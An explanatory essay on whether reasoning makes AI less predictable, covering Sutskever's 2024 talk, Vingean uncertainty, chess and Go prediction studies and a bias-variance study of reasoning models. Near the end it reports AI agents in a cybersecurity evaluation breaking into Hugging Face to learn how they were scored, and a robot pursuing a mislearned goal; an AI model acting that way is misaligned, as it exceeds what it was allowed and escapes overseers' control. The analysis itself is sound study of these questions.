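# Does stronger reasoning make AI less predictable, and can AI learn reliably from little data?

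## The claim and what "unpredictable" can mean

Predictability is the degree to which people can tell in advance what an AI system will do, or how well it will do it. Sample efficiency measures how few examples a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. In a December 2024 talk, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024, said that AI systems become more unpredictable the more they reason, and that future systems will understand things from limited data. Whether the first claim is true depends a good deal on which of several meanings of "unpredictable" is intended.

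### What Sutskever said

Sutskever spoke on Friday 13 December 2024 in Vancouver at NeurIPS, one of the main yearly conferences on machine learning. He was accepting a Test of Time award for a paper he wrote with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. The award goes to papers from ten years earlier that have shaped the field since (Belgrave, Fan and colleagues, 2024, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards*). Most of the talk looked back at that paper and at the method that grew out of it, training ever larger networks on ever more text. Sutskever thought the method was running out of data. He said that computing power keeps growing but data does not, "because we have but one internet" (Dastin, 2024, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*, Reuters). He made the remarks about reasoning in the last few minutes, as speculation about the longer term.

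They rest on an idea from 2014. According to a transcript on the Chinese programming site CSDN, *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*, one of the old slides held that a neural network with ten layers can do anything a person can do in a fraction of a second. Biological neurons are slow, so a person who recognises a face in a tenth of a second cannot have gone through many steps one after another. If artificial neurons are roughly like biological ones, a network with a modest number of layers has room for the same steps. On this view deep learning has mostly been copying human intuition, and Sutskever called the result "very predictable". Reasoning is another matter: "the more it reasons, the more unpredictable it becomes". His example was chess. The really good chess programs, he said, are "unpredictable to the best human chess players". (Dastin's report adds the 37th move of AlphaGo, a program that plays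 the board game Go, but that example is Dastin's own.)

Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A large neural network can reproduce whatever a person does in a fraction of a second.
2. Deep learning up to 2024 mostly reproduced processing of that kind, which is to say intuition.
3. People can foresee what a copy of their own intuition will produce.
4. Reasoning goes beyond intuition, through many steps, and people cannot foresee where it will end. The best chess programs are a case in point.
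5. Future systems will reason far more than those of 2024.
6. So future systems will be far less predictable, and the more they reason, the less predictable they will be.

Premise 3 is partly an addition to what Sutskever said. He said that copies of intuition are predictable but didn't quite say why, and the most likely reason is that the people watching have the same intuitions. The "many steps" in premise 4 are also an addition, though Dastin too takes the argument to be that a system that works through millions of options can reach a result nobody would have guessed.

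The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which is supported by one example. Chess programs both play better and calculate more than human players, so the example cannot show which difference makes their moves hard to foresee. Comparing a program with a grandmaster also does not test the claim that "the more it reasons, the more unpredictable" it becomes, which would require observing what happens as reasoning increases.

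Premise 3 seems at odds with what Sutskever had said moments before, that the language models of the day were "strangely unreliable" and got confused, even while they scored far above people on some tests. The same technology can be both very predictable and strangely unreliable, but only if the two descriptions are about different things.

Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* reports Sutskever's predictions that people will have to deal with "incredibly unpredictable" systems, that "They will understand things from limited data", and that "they will not get confused". He added that he was not saying how or when. He listed these claims but did not say that learning from limited data makes a system unpredictable, or that the two have a common cause.

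One could argue that learning from little data makes a system less predictable. Suppose a system learns a task from five examples instead of five million. Someone trying to predict its behavior on a sixth case can study the same five examples, but they contain little information. More of the answer must depend on what the system brought to the task, which is harder for an outsider to inspect. This argument is reasonable, but Sutskever did not make it. If anything, the third item in the list supports the opposite conclusion, since a system that never gets confused would be easier to count on.

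### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network that takes in a piece of text and gives a probability for each word that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use a text that begins "So long and thanks for". In their illustration the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write something, the computer draws a random number and picks a word in line with those probabilities, as if it were rolling a loaded die. It adds the word to the text and runs the network again. After "all", the probabilities are 0.77 for "the", 0.17 for "your", and so on. This drawing of words is called sampling. (Strictly speaking the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

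A run is one attempt by a model at a task. With the numbers above, two runs would start with the same word only about a third of the time. A setting called temperature controls how often the computer picks a less probable word instead of the most probable one. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable word.

The probabilities come from the network's weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. Jurafsky and Martin describe four stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. A model fresh from pretraining may respond to a question by writing another question, so instruction tuning trains it further on examples of instructions with suitable responses. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses in which people, or another model, have marked one as better. Developers rely on the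 last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, to make reasoning models.

A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Like earlier language models, it samples the steps word by word, and each step becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one. Users of earlier models could get a similar effect by putting worked solutions in the prompt. Training models to reason this way has brought considerable gains, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found to be particularly large on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

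Longer reasoning could, in principle, make a model more or less predictable. A chain of several thousand words has several thousand places where two runs can diverge, and an early difference affects everything after it. But a long chain also gives the model room to notice and correct a mistake, so runs that diverge may still reach the same answer. Someone in the Vancouver audience asked Sutskever whether reasoning would let models catch their own hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. He thought it highly plausible and would not rule out that early reasoning models were already doing it. If so, more reasoning makes the final answer more dependable, even if the steps leading to it vary more.

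*ReSyn* (2026) sets out the steps of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The training program picks a problem. One example, reprinted by Jurafsky and Martin, asks how many cups of seed a man needs to feed the birds one cup a day from December to February. The model writes several candidate solutions, and an automatic checker compares each one with the correct answer, 90, and returns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The program then adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded solutions more probable and the others less probable, and repeats the process with the next problem. The method suits mathematics and computer code because a program can check the results, so no person has to judge them. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the dominant way of training large reasoning models after pretraining.

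The checker usually scores only the end of the solution. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, received one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its output in the right format. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) points out that nothing in the training scored the reasoning itself. The model still developed habits such as checking its own work, without being directly rewarded for them. This gives some support to Sutskever's intuition. Pretraining teaches a model to produce text that people would write, but this later stage favours whatever steps lead to a correct answer, which may not be steps a person would expect.

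### Two ways to learn from a few examples

"Learning from limited data" could refer to either of two ways a trained model can pick up a new task. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples, which changes its weights, so the effect lasts. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, and the user puts examples or instructions into the prompt instead. For example, a prompt might contain three customer emails labelled "complaint" or "enquiry" and a fourth without a label, which the model then labels. Jurafsky and Martin note that what the model learns this way is lost when the conversation ends.

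They also mention that examples with wrong answers can still improve a model's results, so "learning" may be too strong a word for some of this. The examples seem mainly to show the model what sort of task it is and what form the answer should take, and the model could largely do the task already. A model that sorts emails well after three examples has also been pretrained on data that, for current large models, runs to trillions of tokens, so it is not obvious what should count as limited data. Sutskever said in the talk that people still learn from less data than the best algorithms do and generalise much better, meaning that they cope better with cases unlike the ones they learned from. He returned to the point in an interview in November 2025.

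### Five meanings of "unpredictable"

At least five different complaints go by the name of unpredictability.

1. An observer cannot foresee the next action. Someone who has just learned chess watches a master play and has no idea which piece will move next.
2. Repeated runs of the same task differ. The same recipe in the same oven gives a good loaf on Monday and a flat one on Tuesday.
3. Nobody can tell which tasks the system will do correctly. A plumber fixes most leaks, but the customers never know beforehand whether theirs will be one of them.
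4. Nobody can forecast the abilities of the next model. The parents of a six-year-old do not know whether the child will be any good at calculus.
5. Behaviour in new situations does not follow from the training examples. A dog that has learned to stay off the sofa may or may not stay off the armchair.

The chess programs Sutskever mentions are unpredictable in the sense that observers cannot foresee their moves. His remark that language models are strangely unreliable better fits another sense, that observers cannot tell which tasks a model will do well. Bengio and colleagues call this uneven performance "jagged". In early 2026, leading systems answered expert-level science questions but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. If the reconstruction above is right, Sutskever's remark about limited data applies to the example of the dog and the armchair.

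*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures two aspects of unpredictability separately: whether an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using other software) behaves the same way each time it runs, and whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail. By its account, a more capable agent is not automatically more reliable.

An experiment from September 2025 shows how much two of the meanings of "unpredictable" can differ. For Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues gave the language model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times. They set the temperature to zero, which should have made the answers identical, but they got 80 different answers. All thousand responses matched for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New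 York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

The cause was rounding. Computers keep only so many digits of a number, so the result of a long sum depends very slightly on the order in which the numbers are added. Servers change that order according to how many other requests they are handling. When two words are almost tied for first place, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. The team rewrote the calculations to keep the order fixed, and all thousand answers came out the same. The model was now repeatable, but someone who had never seen the answer could predict its next sentence no better than before.

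Whether something is predictable also depends on who is doing the predicting. A chess program with no random element is unpredictable to a grandmaster and completely predictable to a second copy of itself running on the same settings. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) builds this into a definition. In a simple version, for a system that either succeeds or fails,

unpredictability = min E[(p − v)²]

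where v is 1 if the system succeeds and 0 if it fails, p is the probability of success that a predictor gave beforehand, and E is the average over many cases. The minimum is over all the predictors that someone could build with a given amount of data and computing. In other words, take the best forecaster available and see how wrong it still is. If a system succeeds 70% of the time purely by chance, even a perfect forecaster is left with 0.21. If it always fails, the figure is zero, which is a useful reminder that predictable and good are different things.

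The same paper describes six hypothetical self-driving cars that all succeed on 62.5% of their journeys but differ in how easily a passenger can predict which journeys will succeed. One car's success depends on how winding the road is and another's on how thick the fog is, so a passenger who knows the road or the weather can decide whether to get in. Predicting success for two more requires both facts. For the last two, no simple pattern helps, and the passenger is gambling. Predictability here means predicting results, such as a safe arrival or a correct answer, not every action along the way. People often use AI to get something they could not have produced themselves, and being surprising does not make a speech or proof worse.

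A forecaster might also fail for two quite different reasons. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, distinguish uncertainty that comes from having seen too little of a system from uncertainty that comes from randomness in the system itself. More observation reduces only the first kind. A person can know everything about how a die works and still be unable to predict the next roll.

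Schuff and colleagues also tested whether people can tell how predictable a system is. They showed 200 participants twenty decisions by a simple program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative, then asked them to guess its decisions on new reviews and rate how predictable it seemed. The ratings gave some indication of how well people guessed. But when the researchers added random noise to the program, the guesses got worse and the ratings did not fall. Explanations of the program's decisions changed how predictable it seemed without making the guesses more accurate.

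## Predicting a stronger reasoner's actions and its results

Sutskever's remark about chess programs echoes an older argument that nobody can foresee the moves of a player much better than themselves. He left out the second half of that argument, which is that an observer who cannot guess the next move may still be very sure who will win.

### Vinge's principle

The name comes from Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who tried to write about a character with superhuman intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author would have to think of a smarter character's ideas before writing them down.

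Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the same reasoning to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. (Arbital was a website that explained ideas from mathematics and AI safety.) Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making those moves themselves. Its programmers could not play nearly that well, so they gave up the ability to predict its moves when they wrote it.

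The principle holds only if the game is too complicated for anyone to play perfectly and the person predicting has no machine to help. A commenter on the Arbital page questioned the second condition, asking whether someone could work out Deep Blue's exact move by following its program's instructions on paper. This is possible in theory, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A person checking one position a second, day and night, would need more than six years to check as many as Deep Blue did in one second.

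### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a more capable agent will do but confident of the result. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains it with a thought experiment.

Suppose an amateur is playing Deep Blue, and before each of its turns she writes down a probability for every legal move. If there are 20 legal moves and she has no idea which it will choose, she can give each one 5%. Her probabilities will be well calibrated, since moves she rates at 5% will come up 5% of the time. Now suppose RandomBlue replaces Deep Blue, and it picks its moves at random using her probabilities. She has the same expectations about the next move as before, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue, while she should easily beat RandomBlue.

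A surprising move also means opposite things in the two games. If Deep Blue plays a move she thought very unlikely, she should conclude that she is in more trouble than she realised. Deep Blue plays the move its search rates highest, so it has probably found something she missed. If RandomBlue plays the same move, the die has landed on a move she had good reason to think was bad, and her chances have improved.

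The same probabilities can lead to opposite conclusions because her list gives only how likely each move is. It leaves out the connection between Deep Blue choosing a move and that move being good. She is uncertain what Deep Blue will do mostly because she doesn't know which move is best. If she could calculate every line of play to the end, she would know the best move herself and wouldn't need that connection.

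In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, made the same point by imagining a chess game between Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves. To predict either player's move, he would pick the one that looked best to him, so his guess would be the same for both. But because he believes Kasparov is the better player, he can still predict that the game will end in one of the many positions where Kasparov has won.

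In his other example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict which way his friend will turn at any given junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. To predict this, he has to believe that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city, but he does not need to know where the drive starts.

One reader objected that a pinball's path is also impossible to predict, yet everybody knows the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another replied that the odds of each bounce are enough to work out where the ball will finish, but predicting Kasparov's win from the odds of each of his moves also requires knowing that he is trying to win. A third compared Kasparov to a thermostat, which keeps a room at 20 degrees although nobody can say when the heating will come on. This comparison is probably the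 most helpful because thermostats are easy to understand. The result is steady because the actions change to suit the circumstances.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned Vinge's principle into a formal impossibility claim. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines unpredictability as people's inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions a system will take, even if they know its final goals. He defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person. His proof is a short one by contradiction:

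1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, no person is as smart as a superintelligence.
5. So the supposition is false, and no person can accurately predict its decisions.

Step 3 is the weakest. People who cheat at chess by consulting a program on their phone make the same decisions as the program, but nobody thinks this makes them as good at chess. The step works only if "can make the same decisions" means "can work them out by unaided thought". The conclusion then also applies only to unaided thought, so someone could still predict the system by running a copy of it on the same inputs or by using some other program.

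The supposition in step 1 is also very strong, since it covers all the system's decisions. Disproving it shows only that at least one decision can't be predicted. A person could foresee 99 decisions out of 100 without contradicting the proof, because the hundredth might be the one that mattered. Yampolskiy partly accepts this, saying that statistical prediction can still do better than chance and that his result limits how well it can do. But the proof does not establish where that limit lies, so it can't be used to judge whether to expect 99% accuracy or 9%.

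Predicting an action also differs from recognizing why it works after seeing it. A club player who would never have found a grandmaster's move can often see why it works once it is on the board. The proof concerns only what people can predict beforehand.

*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* gives a second version of the proof. It assumes that an intelligent agent needs a good internal model of its surroundings, and that a more intelligent agent has a better one. To predict the more intelligent agent, a less intelligent agent would have to reproduce that better model inside its own worse one, which is a contradiction. The essay argues that it is implausible for the weaker agent to make up for this with a simpler or faster method, because whatever made the stronger agent intelligent should have made it efficient too.

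But a model can be worse overall without being worse on every question, and many predictions need only part of the model. A patient who knows far less medicine than her doctor can still predict that he will tell her to stop smoking.

### Programs that nobody can shortcut

Yampolskiy also appeals to the theory of computation. By Rice's theorem, no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will show a given kind of behaviour. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a version of this argument that Alfonseca and colleagues made about safety in 2021. In this version, an AI runs an arbitrary program and starts harming people if that program ever stops. Knowing whether the AI is safe requires knowing whether the program stops, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no method can determine this for all programs.

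The argument proves too much, because it applies equally to calculators. Someone could build a device that works as a calculator until some arbitrary program stops, and no general method could determine whether such a device would always calculate correctly. Engineers still make reliable calculators, because they only have to understand the one they are making. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this, but add that anyone who says a particular AI is safe still has to show it.

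They prefer their own argument, which starts from the claim that no intelligent system can be certain what it will decide before it has weighed the reasons. If there were a simple procedure for predicting whether the system's behaviour would be safe, the system could run it on itself and know the answer without weighing anything. They conclude that no such procedure can exist. The argument is ingenious, but it seems to confuse knowing what a decision will be with knowing something about it. A chess program has to search to find its move, but it can establish beforehand that the move will be legal. Similarly, a person who hasn't yet decided how to deal with a noisy neighbour can be quite sure that they won't decide to poison him.

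Yampolskiy also borrows the idea of computational irreducibility from Stephen Wolfram. A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to carry out every step. If advanced AI is like this, no theory will reveal its decisions early. However, Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld that points the other way. They studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that keep changing according to a simple rule. For some irreducible automata, they built a coarser automaton that reproduced the large-scale pattern and ignored the small details. Similarly, an engineer can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules.

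Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives the example of a novice who cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board but knows that it will not reach out and knock the board over. Israeli and Goldenfeld's findings in cellular automata don't guarantee that the coarse features of an AI system's behaviour are predictable, or that the predictable ones are the ones people care about. They do mean that irreducibility alone cannot settle whether those features can be predicted. Irreducibility also doesn't rule out carrying out every step on a second computer. This is easy for a chess program, but for a system that deals with people and websites, the copy would need the same replies from them, and those are hard to know in advance.

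### Does skill make play harder to predict?

Yampolskiy suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. One could argue instead that stronger agents are easier to predict, because a bad player can go wrong in dozens of ways, while a good player has to find the good moves, and often there is only one.

Tic-tac-toe is the extreme case. As AI Impacts, a research group, notes on its wiki, nearly everyone learns as a child how to force a draw. A superintelligence could do no better, so any adult can predict how a game against it would end. When the adult has two in a row, the next move is predictable too, because the machine has to block. (The opening move is less certain, since all nine squares lead to a draw if both sides play correctly.)

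Chess is more complicated, but a simple formula shows how the argument might carry over. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, models how players of different strengths choose their moves. In the most basic form of the model that Regan (2016), in *Four Data Science Curveballs*, sets out,

pᵢ / p₁ = exp(−(δᵢ / s)ᶜ)

where p₁ is the probability that the player picks the best move, pᵢ is the probability of some other move, and δᵢ is how much worse that move is according to a chess program. The numbers s and c describe the player. (Regan prefers to transform the probabilities first, but the logic is the same.) Take a move that is half a pawn worse than the best one, and let c be 1. If s is 0.5, the player is about 37% as likely to choose it as the best move. If s is 0.1, the figure is under 1%. So as s shrinks, the player becomes both stronger and easier to predict.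 But if two moves are equally good, δ is zero and they get the same probability, however strong the player is. Regan found that the top two moves tie in 8 to 10% of positions.

*A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds* describes the model's output as a thousand-sided die, with each move marked on a number of sides in proportion to its probability. This amounts to a RandomBlue for every level of skill. The model predicts how often a player of a given rating should choose the same moves as a computer over a set of games, though not which move the player will make next. Agreeing with the computer far more often than predicted is a sign of cheating.

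The formula is only a model, but chess provides a great deal of data to compare it with. Chess players have ratings, which average about 1500 on the free site Lichess and reach 2800 or more for the best human players. Maia is a family of neural networks that predict the move a person of a given rating will play, which is often not the best one. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) tested the largest version of Maia-3. It predicted 52.1% of moves by players rated 900 to 1200, 55.1% at 1500 to 1800, 58.8% at 2100 to 2300 and 61.2% at 2500 to 2800. *Otter* (2026), which uses a different network, found a smaller rise, from 54.7% for players rated up to 1600 to 57.1% for those above 2000. Accuracy rose with rating in both tests, whereas we would expect it to fall if surprise simply grew with skill.

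For players rated above 2800, Maia-3's accuracy drops back to 58.0%. Maia-3 was trained on few games by such players, but Carlson found another reason. Maia predicts by pattern recognition, without looking ahead, while the very best players calculate. When the move Maia ranked most likely contained a tactical mistake, players rated above 3000 avoided it 83% of the time. Carlson therefore added evaluations from Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, for the sixteen moves Maia ranked most likely. Accuracy for players above 3000 rose from 61.1% to 68.4%, making them the easiest players to predict. A small part of the gain came from information about each player's style.

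Carlson removed known programs and accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules, which together had made up at least three quarters of the raw data above 3000, but some of the remaining players may still have been secretly using Stockfish. The results for Go make cheating a less likely explanation. Help from a search program also improved the predictions for Go professionals, though only by about 2%, and did not improve them for amateurs. The gain for professionals was about the same in games from 2025 as in games from 2014 and 2015, before they could learn from superhuman Go programs.

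All this concerns human players, whereas Sutskever was talking about programs. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) compared Stockfish's choices with the moves of people on Lichess. Stockfish picked the same move as players rated up to 1600 in 36.9% of positions, and as players above 2000 in 44.6%. So a strong player who guessed that Stockfish would make the same move as her would be right about 45% of the time, compared with about 5% for a random guess among 20 legal moves. This accuracy is still far too low to predict a whole game. Even someone who was right 90% of the time would have only about a 1.5% chance of guessing 40 moves in a row, if each guess were independent.

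A still better test would give one program more time to choose its moves and check whether they become stranger. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) did something close to this in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*. They limited how many moves ahead Stockfish could search, counting each side's move separately, and compared its choices with those of human players and of Leela, a strong program that learned chess by playing against itself.

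| Stockfish's search depth | Same move as players rated around 1900 | Same move as the strongest Leela |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.1% | 47% |
| 5 | 35.4% | 41% |
| 9 | 39.8% | 46% |
| 11 | 40.6% | 47% |
| 15 | 41.1% | 47% |

After a dip at depth 5, deeper search made Stockfish's moves slightly more like a human player's, so there is no sign here that more reasoning makes moves more surprising. But the last column is some evidence against the view that more reasoning makes them more predictable, because deeper search did not bring Stockfish closer to Leela. Leela did become more like Stockfish as its training went on. Its weakest version agreed with Stockfish at depth 15 on 23% of moves, and its strongest on 47%. Learning to play well seems to make programs more alike, while extra calculation on top of that changes little, at least for these two programs and on positions from ordinary players'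 games.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found one result that fits Sutskever's view better. Their chess model Maia is about as close as chess gets to a copy of human intuition, and adding reasoning, in the form of a short look-ahead search, made it 5 to 10 percentage points worse at predicting people's moves.

They also checked the idea behind Regan's formula and found that Maia and Leela matched the human player more often when the gap between the best move and the second best was bigger. This is partly because, when there is only one good move, it is often obvious, such as recapturing a piece. When several moves are about equally good, even a very strong predictor has to guess. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the moves that Leela chose, and they give such positions as one reason the highest possible accuracy is well below 100%.

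### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played a famously surprising move, move 37, in its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, and went on to win the game. Cade Metz (2016), in *In Two Moves, AlphaGo and Lee Sedol Redefined the Future*, reported that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing that move at one in ten thousand.

That number measures how unusual the move would be for a person, though people sometimes quote it as a measure of how unpredictable AlphaGo was. The estimate came from a network that had learned from human games, much as Maia did. AlphaGo then looked ahead, found that the move was better than the usual ones, and played it. This is probably the best example of what Sutskever meant, since AlphaGo found by further calculation a move that a copy of human intuition would almost never have suggested.

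Two games later, Lee made a move that AlphaGo had also given a one in ten thousand chance of being played, and he won the game. Evidently, the weaker player can make surprising moves too. As in the Deep Blue thought experiment, the unlikely move was bad for the side that had not expected it.

Most of AlphaGo's moves were less unusual. *How much do strong bots agree on moves?*, a post on a Go forum, compares AlphaGo's choices in one game with those of KataGo, a later program. Over roughly the first 120 moves, all but one of AlphaGo's moves were among KataGo's top three, and nearly all of those were its first or second choice. This is only one game, and counting any of three moves as a match is a lenient test, but the post describes the agreement as eerie in places where people would see many possibilities.

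### Proofs that nobody foresaw

A Go move is hard to verify even after it is played, because nobody can play out every possible reply. Mathematical proofs are easier to verify, and in autumn 2026 AI systems produced several that few people expected.

The school method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which are square tables of numbers, takes about n³ steps. Mathematicians had spent decades bringing the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37, and many believed that the lowest possible exponent was 2. Andreas Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes an AI-generated proof, released by OpenAI in November, that the exponent is exactly 9/4. This means that doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8, and no method can do better for large enough n.

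In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

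These cases don't fit well with the idea that results are easier to predict than actions. In chess, the predictable result is a win, which counts the same whichever moves lead to it. With the matrix problem, someone might have predicted that a strong enough system would find the exponent, but many of the leading experts would have given the wrong number. People could predict neither the steps nor the answer, only that a successful proof would pass a check.

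OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and the Unique Games proof also has a Lean version. To know that such a proof is correct, a mathematician has to understand what the theorem states, but does not have to be able to think of the proof or even follow all of it. So people can rely on the work of a system that no one can come close to predicting, provided that checking the work is much easier than finding it.

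### When the goal is uncertain

Arbital's and Yudkowsky's claims about predictable results all assume that the observer knows the agent's goal. This assumption was safe for Deep Blue, because its programmers had written the goal into it. Yampolskiy points out that in harder cases people may know a system's goal only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better". Current AI systems also get their goals through training, and their developers cannot read off afterwards what the systems have learned.

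Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of a robot that learns to find the red square in a maze. Its designers assume that it wants to solve mazes, but it has learned to like red ground, which leads to the same behaviour in the maze. When they let it out into the world, it finds some red paint and starts painting the floor.

Suppose people are 90% sure that a system has the goal they intended. If it achieves its goals half the time, they get what they want with probability 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. If it almost always succeeds, that probability rises to nearly 90%, and greater skill cannot raise it above 90%. The chance that it achieves a goal they did not want also rises, from 5% to nearly 10%. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* argues on similar grounds that people need to know a system's goal more precisely as it becomes more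 capable, because a system that pursues a roughly correct goal hard enough can do real damage.

Surprises also become harder to interpret. If a friend takes an unexpected turn on the way to the airport, the passenger assumes that he knows a shortcut, but if the driver is a stranger, she might wonder whether they are going to the airport at all.

People know Kasparov's goal mainly from watching him and others play chess, and it has served them well as a guide to games they had not yet seen. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore seem to go too far in concluding that using a system's goal to predict its behaviour is circular, at least if the goal is just a summary of how the system behaves. A track record is evidence, but it is weaker in situations unlike those it came from, and capable systems are good at getting into new situations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity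 evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. People cannot take for granted that agents like these will stay within the task they are given, as Yudkowsky's novice could with the chess program, which was sure not to knock over the board.

A system's goals matter less when its work can be checked. The proof checker Lean accepts or rejects a proof regardless of the goals of the system that wrote it. No comparable checker exists for business plans, or for most of what people ask AI agents to do.

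## Does longer reasoning make errors less consistent?

A system that pursues the wrong goal should fail the same way each time, while a muddled system should fail in different ways. One way to tell them apart is to give a model the same task many times, as Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) did with several reasoning models in *The Hot Mess of AI*. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that changed from one run to the next. This resembles Sutskever's claim that more reasoning makes a system more unpredictable, but the measure is easy to misread.

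### Splitting error into bias and variance

Suppose a model answers the same multiple-choice question many times. Its bias is the part of the error that recurs on every run, and its variance is the part that changes from run to run:

error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistake every time, and close to 1 if hardly any of the error recurs.

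The arithmetic is simplest with squared error, also called the Brier score. Each run's answer becomes a list with 1 for the option the model chose and 0 for the others. The correct answer becomes a list in the same way, and the score is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. A right answer scores 0, and a wrong one scores 2 because the lists differ in two places.

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and gives each of two wrong answers 20% of the time. Each wrong answer has an error of 2, so the average error is 0.4 × 2, or 0.80. The model's average answer is 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, while a perfect model's would be 1, 0 and 0, so bias² is 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.24. The other 0.56 is variance, and the error-incoherence is 0.56 / 0.80, or 0.70. The table adds a better model and a much worse one.

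| How the model answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time, two wrong answers at 20% each | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Right 90% of the time, one wrong answer at 10% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Always the same wrong answer | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |

The model that is right 90% of the time is far more predictable than the one that is right 60% of the time, yet it is more "incoherent". In this example the variance is the chance that two runs disagree, which is 18% for the better model and 56% for the other. Variance is therefore the better measure of whether a model will repeat itself, because error-incoherence describes only its errors. If a question has only one plausible wrong answer, the error-incoherence on that question equals the model's accuracy, so improving the model is enough to raise it.

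*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post by RobertM, makes much the same complaint. It says that a rock would count as extremely coherent, and it gives the example of a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. That model would almost never go wrong, but it would count as extremely incoherent because nearly all of its error would be variance.

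Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this property and say they want to separate the type of error from the amount. For most of their results they use cross-entropy instead of squared error. Cross-entropy depends on the logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct answer, so it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. They found the same general pattern with squared error.

### What the experiments found

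The team tested Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and the open Qwen3 models. The multiple-choice tests were GPQA, which has difficult science questions, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. In SWE-bench, the models worked as agents and tried to fix bugs in real software. The team also asked safety questions, such as how the model would feel about being unplugged.

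Each model did each task at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, the team ran each model three times with each of ten sets of example questions in the prompt, so some of the variance comes from changes to the prompt and not from random word choice. The team also asked the models from Anthropic and OpenAI to give a probability for every option, so that their answers could show uncertainty instead of being guesses. On SWE-bench, the team recorded which automatic tests the repaired software passed. If the software fails two tests out of ten on every run, the error is all bias when the same two fail each time, and partly variance when they change.

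The most consistent result is that error-incoherence rose with reasoning length. The team found this by grouping questions according to how much reasoning a model wrote on average, and they found the same pattern on SWE-bench when they counted actions instead of words. In one of the most extreme cases, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every run when asked a question about being disconnected.

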